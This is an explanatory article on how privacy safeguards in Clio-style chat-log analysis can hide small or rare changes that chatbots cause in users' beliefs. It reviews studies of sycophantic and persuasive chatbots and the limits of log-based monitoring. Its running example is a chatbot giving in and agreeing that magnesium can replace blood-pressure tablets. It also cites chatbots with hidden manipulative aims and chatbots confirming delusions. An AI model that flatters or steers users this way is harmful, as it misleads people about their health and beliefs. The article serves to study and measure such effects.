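# How privacy aggregation thresholds hide rare or small influence effects in chat-log analysis

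## How companies analyse chat logs without reading them

Chat-log analysis is the study of large numbers of conversations between people and AI chatbots. The companies that run the chatbots do most of it, because they hold the logs, and their staff mostly don't read the conversations. Instead, language models summarise the conversations, software groups the summaries, and analysts see descriptions and counts of the groups. To prevent users from being identified, companies also withhold small groups, remove identifying details and sometimes add random noise. These steps can hide evidence that a chatbot is changing what people believe, particularly when the change is slight or affects few people.

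Suppose that over one month, forty users of a chatbot wrongly come to believe that a magnesium supplement can replace their blood-pressure tablets. Each asked the chatbot about it and got an agreeable answer, and some have stopped taking the tablets. An analyst at the company opens that month's usage dashboard and finds a group of several hundred conversations about supplements and blood pressure, roughly as many as the month before. The dashboard doesn't distinguish the forty from people who asked the same question and kept taking their tablets, so the analyst doesn't look further.

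The forty may not even be in the data, since companies usually analyse a sample. If the company draws one conversation in a hundred, and each of the forty had a single conversation on the subject, there is a two-in-three chance that the sample includes none of those conversations.

### From a conversation to a cluster

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, built it, and *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes its design in detail. Anthropic compared it at the time to Google Trends, which shows what a population searches for without showing who searched. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Other companies and researchers have built similar systems. "Clio-style pipeline" is a convenient name for any system in which language models summarise conversations,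 group the summaries and show analysts only descriptions and counts of the groups.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, divides the system into four language models. An extractor summarises each conversation, an embedder turns the summaries into numbers so that software can group them, a summariser describes each group, and an auditor checks the descriptions for private information.

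One of the forty users, for example, is a 58-year-old woman who runs a bakery in a small town. She tells the chatbot the names of her town, her doctor and her tablets, and asks whether magnesium would do the same job as the tablets. The chatbot hedges at first, but agrees after she objects. In her ninth and last message, she writes that she will stop taking the tablets on Monday.

Clio begins with a random sample, which Anthropic has drawn in two ways. In the first, Anthropic selects conversations directly, so long and short ones are equally likely to be selected. In the second, it selects individual chatbot replies and keeps only the latest selected reply from each conversation. Under this second method, the baker's conversation, with nine replies, is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one. But Clio then receives the transcript only up to the selected reply,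 so unless that is the ninth, the transcript stops before the baker announces her decision.

The next step is **facet extraction**. A facet is a question that the system answers for every conversation, such as its topic, its language or what the user wanted. A short program can answer some of these, for instance by counting messages. A language model answers the rest by reading the transcript, with instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For the baker, the answer to "what is the user's overall request?" might be that she wanted to know whether a mineral supplement can help to control high blood pressure. This answer leaves out the town, the doctor and the bakery. It also leaves out her decision to stop the tablets, because the question was about her request.

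The embedder then converts this sentence into a **text embedding**, a list of 768 numbers. These numbers work like coordinates, so texts with similar meanings get points close together. The baker's point is near those of people who asked about salt or potassium and far from those of people with broken code.

To divide the points into groups, Clio uses an algorithm called **k-means**, in which k stands for the number of clusters and the people running the analysis choose it in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the points and assigns every point to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points and assigns the points again, and it goes on doing this until the assignments stop changing. Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the sum

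Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

where xᵢ is the point for conversation i and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of the cluster that the conversation belongs to. Every conversation ends up in exactly one cluster, including those that fit nowhere very well. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the grouping can be poor for rare topics.

Anthropic keeps its values of k, the number of clusters, secret because they would reveal how much coordinated misuse could occur before it formed its own cluster. If k is small, the conversations of people who share a false belief are very likely to be absorbed into a larger cluster on the same topic. The paper's cost estimate of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations gives a hint of the scale, since it assumes about 100 conversations per cluster.

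A more capable model then writes the **cluster descriptions**. For each cluster, it reads only summaries, 50 chosen at random from inside the cluster and 50 from just outside it, and writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The baker's cluster might be named "Advise on diet and supplements for high blood pressure".

A large run produces thousands of clusters, too many to browse as a list, so Clio arranges them in a **hierarchy**. It embeds the cluster names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. After merging duplicates, the model assigns every cluster to the category that fits it best, and the process repeats until the top level is short enough to read. The higher levels lose a lot of detail. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations,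 one user had asked for concepts that are real epistemologically but not metaphysically, and another had asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. Clio put both conversations in the top-level category "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields".

The analyst finally sees a map of clusters and a tree that runs from broad categories down to narrow ones. Clicking on a cluster brings up its description, size, breakdown by other facets such as language, and growth or decline over time. The baker's conversation is now one of perhaps 400 under a heading about diet and supplements. The summary might have included her decision if an analyst had thought to ask a different question at the start, such as whether the user decided to stop a treatment.

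### Safeguards and how well they work

Clio-style pipelines draw on three kinds of safeguard. An aggregation threshold is the minimum number of conversations and of separate accounts a cluster needs before analysts can see it. Redaction means leaving identifying details out of the summaries and descriptions, or deleting them later. Noise is random error that a company adds to its figures so that one person's data makes little visible difference.

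Clio uses thresholds and redaction, and its auditor removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Clio adds no noise and has no formal privacy guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any output can depend on a single record. Tamkin and colleagues explain that such definitions are difficult to apply to free-text descriptions. *Urania* (2025), which introduced a differentially private pipeline for summarising chatbot conversations, names Clio among the earlier systems that lack a formal guarantee.

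Tamkin and colleagues offer a test of privacy rather than a proof. They had a language model grade text from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the text could identify a person, 2 that it could identify an organisation or community, 3 that it narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people, and 5 that it contains no identifying detail. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

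The fall from 10% to 1.5% is large enough to survive a good deal of error in the grading, but the smaller figures are softer than they look. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test cases, which Tamkin and colleagues had made difficult on purpose. An error rate of 2% would still be as large as the 1.5% that the grader found among the summaries. And the clean result for cluster descriptions may rest on few cases. At 100 conversations per cluster, 5,000 conversations yield about 50 descriptions, and finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. (The paper's own list of runs gives 25,000 conversations for this test, which would bring that ceiling down to about 1.2%.)

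In 2026, Anthropic also gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the clusters from three studies and two weeks to try to identify users. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the researchers identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it switches off the thresholds and the auditor, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Those staff could in principle find the forty users, but they would need a reason to look, and a polite conversation about magnesium does not resemble the spam networks and account resellers that Tamkin and colleagues report catching this way.

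### Who uses these pipelines in 2026

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team measures "Claude's effect on how people think, work, and relate to one another", according to the company's *Societal Impacts* page. Its economists track how people use Claude at work, and the company now samples conversations every day for this purpose and links the usage data to survey answers (Anthropic, 2026). In spring 2026, Anthropic opened its research to outside groups for the first time. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations, on subjects such as how people feel while using Claude and how much time coding agents save. The teams received only categories and counts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes statistics under the name Signals for policymakers, employers, researchers and journalists. It sorts messages into fixed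 categories instead of discovering clusters, and its first release drew on 100,000 messages a month. OpenAI combines all three safeguards by removing identifying details, withholding figures for small groups and adding noise (OpenAI, 2026). The charts on its *Signals individual data* page show what people talk about, how much of it is for work, and how use differs by age group and country, but not whether anyone changed their mind.

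### Sampling error, effect size and power

The percentages in such reports can rest on very few conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from a single week and reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations. That is about 25 conversations if the whole sample was American, and fewer if it was not. Breaches of Anthropic's election rules, at 0.002%, would come to about five. Another random sample from the same week would have given somewhat different counts. This variation, called **sampling error**, is considerable for a count of 25, since the true rate could plausibly correspond to anything from 16 to 37 conversations per sample.

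Sampling error also limits what a study can learn about changes in belief. A researcher might recruit 400 people, pick 200 at random to discuss supplements with a chatbot, and have the other 200 discuss something else. Everyone would then rate, from 0 to 100, how sure they are that magnesium can replace blood-pressure tablets. Say the ratings have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ, of 25 points. If the chatbot really does raise the average rating by 5 points, the **effect size** is that change divided by the standard deviation, or 5/25 = 0.2. This lets researchers compare studies that use different scales.

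The researcher will not observe a difference of exactly 5 points. With 200 people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points,

so one run of the study might give 2 points and another 8. By the usual convention, researchers report an effect only if a difference as large as theirs would turn up by chance in fewer than 5% of studies when there is no effect. Here that means a difference of at least 1.96 × 2.5 = 4.9 points. **Statistical power** is the probability that a study clears this bar when the effect is real. With a true effect of 5 points and a bar at 4.9, the power is only about 52%. Nearly half of all such studies would miss an effect that exists.

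The **minimum detectable effect** is the smallest true effect that a study finds with 80% probability when testing at the 5% level. For two groups of n people each, and a standard deviation of σ, it is approximately

2.8 × σ × √(2/n).

In the example, the minimum detectable effect is 7 points, or an effect size of 0.28. To detect the 5-point effect with 80% probability, the researcher would need about 393 people in each group instead of 200. Halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many people because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

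Changes of about this size appear in real data. The Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Usar o Claude faz diferença no bem-estar?* (2026) that Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users and questioned 624 of them again six months later. Among those 624, average confidence in their own abilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the effect size would be about 0.11. If each person's two answers also correlated at 0.5, the minimum detectable effect would be about 0.09 points, almost the same as the observed drop. Among users aged 18 to 24, the drop was larger, at 0.27 points. The study had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, and Anthropic found no evidence that changes in how people used the chatbot explained the decline.

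## What an influence effect is and how large it tends to be

An **influence effect** is a change in a user's beliefs, values or choices caused by talking with the chatbot. The word "caused" implies a comparison with what the same person would otherwise have believed. Let Yᵢ(1) be how sure user i is, after the conversation, that magnesium can replace blood-pressure tablets, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let Yᵢ(0) be how sure the same user would have been at that moment without the conversation. The effect on that user is

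Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Nobody can observe the same user both with and without the conversation, so researchers compare groups of people and estimate an average effect. The estimate also depends on what they compare the conversation with. Without the chatbot, the baker might have asked a pharmacist, searched the web or used a less agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) covers two experiments with 1,604 people that compared AI responses affirming what the user had done with responses that did not. Those experiments measure the effect of affirmation, not the overall effect of using a chatbot.

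A topic of conversation is not an influence effect, because people often ask about claims that they never come to believe.

A chatbot can flatter or mislead someone without changing their beliefs, so its behaviour is not itself an influence effect. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,035 conversations and measured how much each participant's belief changed. They also scored the transcripts on nine measures from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight had no significant correlation with the size of the change. The ninth, an overall rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. A company that counts manipulative-looking replies would therefore learn very little about whose beliefs had changed.

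Finally, a user may have held the belief all along. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge statements before and after reading an AI-written answer. On factual statements, participants agreed with the AI 63.3% of the time before reading its answer and 80.0% afterwards. Someone who saw only the later judgements might credit the AI with all of that 80% agreement. But strengthening a belief that someone already holds also counts as influence. In 28.7% of trials, participants became surer of a view that the AI shared, while in 21.0% they reversed their view to match the AI's. The baker, who objected when the chatbot hedged, may well have become surer of an existing belief.

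### Four shapes of influence

An average effect gives little information about how the change is spread across people. Each invented dataset below lists the true effect on each of ten users, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Shape | Effect on each user | Mean | Mean ignoring direction | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight shift in nearly everyone | 4, 5, 6, 5, 0, 7, 6, 5, 7, 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.0 |
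| Large shift in a few people | 0, 0, 0, 30, 0, 0, 0, 20, 0, 0 | 5 | 5 | 10.8 |
| Shift confined to one group | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 10, 12 | 3 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Opposite shifts that cancel | 10, −10, 8, −8, 12, −12, 9, −9, 11, −11 | 0 | 10 | 10.6 |

A slight shift in nearly everyone and a large shift in a few people have the same mean here, but they can have very different consequences. Suppose every user starts at 50 and stops taking the tablets on reaching 70. The slight shift takes nobody past 57, so nobody stops, while the large shift takes two people to 70 or beyond, so both stop. A study that reports only the mean cannot distinguish the two cases.

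Most of the changes Wu and colleagues recorded lie between 0 and 25 points towards the AI's position, but a second, smaller peak near 50 points represents people who reversed their view. If the reversals, which made up 21% of trials, averaged 50 points, they would account for most of the overall average, contributing 10.5 of about 13 points.

In the dataset where the shift is confined to one group, suppose the last three users write in Spanish and the other seven in English. The Spanish speakers move by 10 points on average, but the overall mean is only 3. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a study of American voters that also found a difference between groups. In late summer 2024, David Rand's team had over 2,300 people rate their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100 and then talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that argued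 for one of them. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking with the pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking with the pro-Harris one. Chatbots that supported a voter's own candidate had little effect, perhaps partly because those voters were already near the top of the scale. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) notes that researchers disagree about how much groups differ in their response to the same message.

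A chatbot that agrees with everyone can shift people's views in opposite directions. For example, supporters and opponents of gun control can both become firmer in their views while the average stays the same. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics, in which agreeable chatbots made attitudes more extreme.

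The evidence from more ordinary discussions is weaker. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six AI models. Three quarters discussed policy proposals, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade. Among people who discussed policy, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rise was statistically significant compared with opinions before the conversation, but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed, so if people did move apart, it wasn't along party lines.

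### Why a 16-point change can be a small effect

Shen and colleagues studied advice that people routinely seek from chatbots. Each participant chose a question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The participant then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and rated the statement again. In four of the experiment's six versions, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either for or against the participant's interests. Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, but the effect size was only 0.148. A smaller replication with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same results, 15.8 points and 0.167.

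The two figures differ so much because the 15.7 points ignore direction. If one person moves from 40 to 58 and another from 60 to 45, the average movement is 16.5 points, but the average rating rises by only 1.5. The effect size keeps the direction. Since the changes had a standard deviation of 22.4 points, an effect size of 0.148 implies a net shift of about

0.148 × 22.4 = 3.3 points.

Random changes alone would produce a large average movement. If changes followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 22.4, the average movement would be 22.4 × √(2/π), or about 17.9 points. The observed average of 15.7 points is therefore not enough to show that the chatbot influenced anyone, since some people answer differently when they see the same question again.

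The net shift combines results from chatbots that pushed people towards a harmful belief with results from chatbots that had a benign aim or none, so some of the influence may have cancelled out. Shen and colleagues found that a harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds of a participant moving towards the harmful belief.

Effect sizes from different papers also need some care, because researchers don't all divide by the same standard deviation. The figures from Shen and colleagues appear to use the spread of the changes, while *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) uses the spread of ratings before the conversation. If ratings before and after have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the changes is

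σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

At a correlation of 0.5, the two methods give the same effect size. At 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.63σ, so dividing by it makes the same shift look about 1.6 times as large.

Wu and colleagues found larger net shifts than Shen and colleagues did, averaging 15.4 points for factual statements and 10.9 for opinions. These averages count movement towards the AI's position as positive and movement away from it as negative. Answers in a neutral tone moved people by 15.6 points, compared with 13.2 for very confident answers and 10.6 for hesitant ones. Extra detail added 3.7 points, as estimated by a statistical model. The setting probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, because each answer in Wu and colleagues' study addressed exactly the statement that participants were rating, and the AI was always right on factual statements. The study also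 had no group that rated the statements twice without seeing an AI answer, so the averages may include changes that would have happened anyway.

### When chatbots try to persuade

The largest of these experiments took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 adults talk with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the later ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Random changes of mind occur in both groups, so they largely cancel out.

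Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 8.8 points in one part of the study and 9.0 in another. A month later, 3.2 and 3.8 points remained. A 200-word message from the same model, with no conversation, shifted opinions by 6.1 points at first and 3.0 after a month. Conversations were therefore clearly more persuasive than the message at first, but only slightly more persuasive after a month.

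Across all the models and methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, the average shift was 9.4 points, and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. For the combinations of model and instructions that they predicted would persuade best, the average was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among those who initially disagreed. Models persuaded more when they made more factual claims, whether or not the claims were true, and the number of claims alone accounted for 44% of the variation in effects between versions of the experiment. An analyst searching logs for manipulative language would probably overlook a list of factual claims.

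Effects are larger when a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory that the person believes. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), a single AI message written for the individual reduced belief by 10.3 points compared with a control group, and a full conversation reduced it by about 13. *Just the Facts* reports the difference of about 2.8 points as 0.19 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. On that basis, the effect size was about 0.7 for the single message and almost 0.9 for the conversation.

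### What the experiments had that logs lack

In all of these studies, before the AI could influence people, they were asked what they believed. A chat log contains only what a user chose to write, and the first message often doesn't state a belief. Even when users state a view, they rarely say how sure they are, so an analyst would struggle to notice a shift from 50 to 55.

Most of the experiments also had a control group. Hewitt and colleagues used theirs to check whether the discussions had changed people's views. Average opinions among people who discussed policy moved in directions similar to those seen when citizens debate the same proposals in organised groups, but the researchers found no such pattern among people who chatted about travel. In ordinary use, people aren't randomly assigned to ask about magnesium. Those who ask may already be starting to doubt their tablets, and might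 have stopped taking them anyway.

Hackenburg's and Rand's teams followed up with participants a month later and found that the effects had weakened but not disappeared. Shen's team did not follow up, and they acknowledge that the changes they measured could be temporary. A company can see whether a user returns to the chatbot, but the user may never mention the subject again.

### The range that a log study would have to detect

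The table puts the net shifts on a common scale. Effect sizes marked with an asterisk are only rough estimates, which assume a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the earlier magnesium example.

| Experiment | Net shift, in points out of 100 | Approximate effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Science News on voters hearing from the other side | 2.3 to 4 | 0.09 to 0.16* |
| Shen and colleagues, everyday advice | 3.3 | 0.15 |
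| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o after a month | 3.2 to 3.8 | 0.13 to 0.15* |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o on the day | 8.8 to 9.0 | 0.35 to 0.36* |
| Wu and colleagues, single AI answers | 10.9 to 15.4 | 0.44 to 0.62* |
| *Just the Facts*, conspiracy theories | 10.3 to 13 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

For most subjects, the range to plan for is probably about 0.1 to 0.4. The higher figures come from answers aimed at one exact statement or arguments against one particular belief, and ordinary chatbots have no instructions to change anyone's mind. Effects could still be larger, because people may return to the same subject for months, whereas these experiments tested brief exposures. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart.

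This range applies only to people who discussed the subject. A log study that includes other users will find a smaller average shift. Suppose the forty magnesium users were among 400 people who asked about supplements and blood pressure, and that each of the forty moved by 50 points while the others did not move. The average shift among the 400 would be 5 points, an effect size of 0.2. Among 10,000 people who asked any question about health, the average shift would be 0.2 points, an effect size of 0.008.

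## Why single conversations cannot show a person changing

Measuring a change in someone's beliefs takes at least two readings from that person at different times. A Clio-style pipeline usually has only one, because it samples and summarises each conversation separately. It can count the accounts in a cluster, but it does not compare one user's conversations with each other. An analyst therefore cannot tell whether someone who asked about magnesium in May had also asked about it in March.

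### The starting point and the slow drift

Suppose the baker had talked to the chatbot about her tablets twelve times over three months instead of once. At first, her confidence that magnesium could replace them is 30 out of 100, and each conversation raises it by 3 points, so she ends at 66. If the company's sample includes only the sixth conversation, the transcript shows a woman who seems undecided and whose confidence barely changes, from 45 to 48. The analyst can't tell whether she has thought this for ten years or only since the spring.

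Linking the sampled conversations afterwards would rarely help. If the company samples one conversation in a hundred, the chance of drawing two or more of the baker's twelve conversations is about 0.6%. To see her drift, it would have to sample users instead and take every conversation each user had.

Some real histories are far longer than the baker's. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes participants who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over hundreds of conversations within a few months. Change may also come early. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of about a million chat logs, people settle into ways of wording their requests within three to five sessions and then keep them. This finding is about wording, not beliefs, but if beliefs changed as quickly, most conversations sampled from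 a regular user would come from after the change.

Links between conversations also make averages more precise. Take a company that could somehow score beliefs from transcripts, and that compares 200 users in March with 200 different users in May. With the same spread of ratings as in the earlier magnesium experiment (σ = 25 points), the standard error of the difference is again 2.5 points. If the company scores the same 200 people twice, and their two scores have a correlation of ρ, the standard error is

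σ√(2(1 − ρ)/n).

At a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.1 points, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 7 points to about 3. Without linking each person's conversations, the company would need five times as many people in each month to detect an effect that small. But if it links them, it must protect everything a person has written, which is harder than protecting one conversation.

### People changing and different people arriving

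An unlinked sample can still show that the average belief among users has risen, but the rise may have nothing to do with anyone changing their mind. Suppose that nobody leaves between March and May, and that newcomers make up a share s of May's users. Then

change in the average = (1 − s) × (average change among existing users) + s × (newcomers' average − March average).

Suppose the March average is 30 and half of May's users are new. The average rises to 35 if existing users stay at 30 and newcomers arrive at 40, or if existing users rise by 5 points and newcomers arrive at 35. If existing users rise by 10 points and newcomers arrive at 20, the average stays at 30.

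Microsoft's logs contain an example of this confusion. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied users of the company's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They randomly sampled about 1,000 conversations a day, without linking those from the same user, and separately collected the full histories of 11,905 users. To focus on people who had only recently started using the chatbot, they excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months.

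In the random sample, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. This does not show that people were learning to do more with the chatbot. In individual users' histories, the least active users did not significantly change the kinds of task they brought, and changes among the others were usually much smaller than in the random sample. On the measures that changed within individual histories, the population shifted about three times as much. Messages per conversation rose in the random sample but fell among moderately active users.

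To find out why, Hicke and Tomlinson took people who had used the chatbot on only one to four days and grouped them by when they started. Those who started later behaved differently from the beginning, in the same direction as the overall trend, and these new arrivals accounted for most of the apparent learning.

These are habits of use, so they don't show how stable people's beliefs are. The averages could also hide users who changed in opposite directions, as Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge. But the study shows that a company can link conversations without publishing anyone's history, since every figure in it covers more than 200 users.

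Following a person over time also depends on how reliably their conversations can be linked. Microsoft identified users by account logins and cookies. For the public WildChat collection, Hicke and Tomlinson had only scrambled internet addresses, which can split one person who changes devices into two users or merge a household into one. After they removed suspicious addresses, about 2.5 million conversations remained from 1.8 million addresses, an average of fewer than 1.4 each, so most of these "users" have hardly any history to follow.

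Even a complete conversation history can leave it unclear why a person changed. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) distinguish people who revise a belief because of new evidence from people who drift because a chatbot keeps nudging them. The researchers found no large collection of real conversations with the labels needed to study this, so they built 2,400 artificial histories instead.

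### A week of Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the main attempt to find harmful influence in a company's logs. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used Clio to examine 1,499,397 conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were interested in every way that a chatbot might disempower people, but privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they could not connect one person's conversations. They therefore concentrated on what they call situational disempowerment, which has three forms. A person may believe something false about the world (reality distortion), make moral judgments that are not truly their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their own values (action distortion).

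A transcript rarely reveals a person's own values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the **potential** for distortion. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient knows about the illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor uses this control. Distortion is **actualised** when the user adopts a false belief, takes on a value that isn't their own or does something they regret.

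A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on each form of potential and on warning signs such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. It also checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that the distortion had been actualised. Finally, it described the behaviour in each transcript, and Clio clustered the descriptions.

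Severe potential for reality distortion, where Claude might confirm a delusion or invent facts, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. Severe potential of the other two forms was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of all conversations.

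Sharma and colleagues tested the screening step by running the full analysis on 5,000 unscreened conversations. The small model used for screening would have discarded 12% of those with moderate or severe potential or warning signs. If it missed severe reality distortion potential at a similar rate in the main study, the true figure would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This correction is uncertain because the small model discarded 93% of conversations in the main study, compared with 78% in the test, and may have missed a different share of cases.

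The ratings were also approximate. On 350 ratings of 50 conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed exactly with a human 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Since "moderate" and "severe" are one level apart, a one-level disagreement can change the measured rate of severe cases.

### What counted as an actual change

The model checked users' statements to determine whether a distortion was actualised. The three forms had different rules, so their rates differed.

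| Form of distortion | Clustered conversations with moderate or severe potential | What the transcript had to contain | Actualised, as a share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 7,200 | A clear statement of a new or stronger false belief, or of an action based on one | 0.048% |
| Action | 13,172 | An action prompted by Claude, and regret about it | 0.018% |
| Value judgment | 7,883 | A value taken from Claude, and later regret or rejection of it | None found |

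The 0.048% rate for reality distortion has a 95% confidence interval of 0.045% to 0.052%, and the 0.018% rate for action distortion has one of 0.016% to 0.021%. These intervals are narrow because the sample is huge, but they reflect only sampling error, not the error from missing changes that users never mentioned.

The rates correspond to about 720 and 270 conversations. These are roughly 10% of the conversations with reality distortion potential, 2% of those with action distortion potential and none of those with value judgment distortion potential. People may really adopt false beliefs more often than foreign values. But the rates also fall as the rules become more demanding, and a user can state a new belief immediately, whereas regret usually takes time.

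The rules can miss a case like the baker's, whose original conversation ended with her plan to stop taking the tablets on Monday. Under the instructions, the model must not infer a change from plans or statements about the future, so unless she also says she is convinced, the correct answer is "unknown". Suppose she does stop, feels dizzy on Thursday and opens a new conversation to say that she regrets it. The rules require the advice and the regret to appear in the same conversation, but here they are in separate ones, so neither transcript counts as actualised action distortion.

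This caution is reasonable, because people say "that makes sense" to be polite, and a model that counted every such remark as a change of belief would produce many false alarms. But the caution leaves the study least able to detect changes that people don't notice in themselves. Most users in the cases of actualised reality distortion kept their new beliefs and expressed no regret.

Sharma and colleagues state that finding no actualised value judgment distortion is not evidence that none occurred. People can absorb someone else's values for years before they realise it, if they ever do. The researchers tested their instructions for the other two forms of distortion on a handful of known cases, but they had no such cases for value judgments, so nobody knows whether the model would have recognised one.

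Single transcripts do show some change, particularly long ones. Many of the clusters describe conversations of dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and in most clusters with reality distortion potential, the claims grew more elaborate during the conversation. Someone might begin by wondering about a neighbour and end by describing a conspiracy involving the police. Such cases are the easiest to catch because the same transcript contains both the user's starting point and their later position. The same change is much harder to find when it is spread over forty short conversations.

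### A rise with several explanations

One week of data cannot show whether the problem is growing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps longer. They analysed 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over the period and rose sharply around June 2025.

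Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 came out shortly before the rise and may have contributed to it. But the rise continued gradually over several months, which a single release would not fully explain. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain it either, since the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects.

Other possible explanations are that more of the people giving ratings were in distress, or that users became more comfortable telling Claude about their distress. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which covers 138,000 conversations from participants' own ChatGPT histories, reports that people disclosed more varied personal information over time. If Claude's users did the same, transcripts would contain more signs of vulnerability even if nobody had become more vulnerable.

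Better models could also have produced the rise by giving people less to complain about. Imagine 1,000 rated conversations, of which 50 show disempowerment potential and 200 are complaints about broken code. If a new model gets the code right, those 200 people have no reason to leave a rating. The total falls to 800, and the rate of disempowerment potential rises from 5% to 6.25% even though the 50 conversations haven't changed. Sharma and colleagues drew about the same number of ratings from each month, so a fall in the total would not show up in their data. The share of thumbs up rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

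Following the same users through the year would have settled part of the question. If the rate rose among people who were already using and rating Claude in 2024, new users could not be the whole cause. Users' greater openness would be harder to rule out as a cause, because the same person may say more in the second year.

### When people say that they have changed

Looking for actualised distortion in transcripts assumes that people's words reveal whether they have changed. An experiment on Reddit allows a partial test of this assumption, because the researchers had both the conversations and a record of what people did afterwards.

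In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven Reddit communities between August 2023 and April 2024. The researchers invited people to talk with a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and a separate program had also rated it as toxic. They randomly assigned some of the 893 people who agreed to a control group, which heard nothing more. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 messaged the others and tried to get them to think about their behaviour. Depending on the version, it told stories, appealed to the community's rules or asked open questions.

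In 21% of the 553 conversations, participants reflected on how they behaved online. The share rose from 12% in the first round to 34% in the second, after the researchers made the chatbots more casual and less focused on the removed comment. One participant said their upbringing had taught them to hit back, and another promised to try to spread less toxicity. An analyst who saw only these transcripts could reasonably have reported that the chatbots were changing people.

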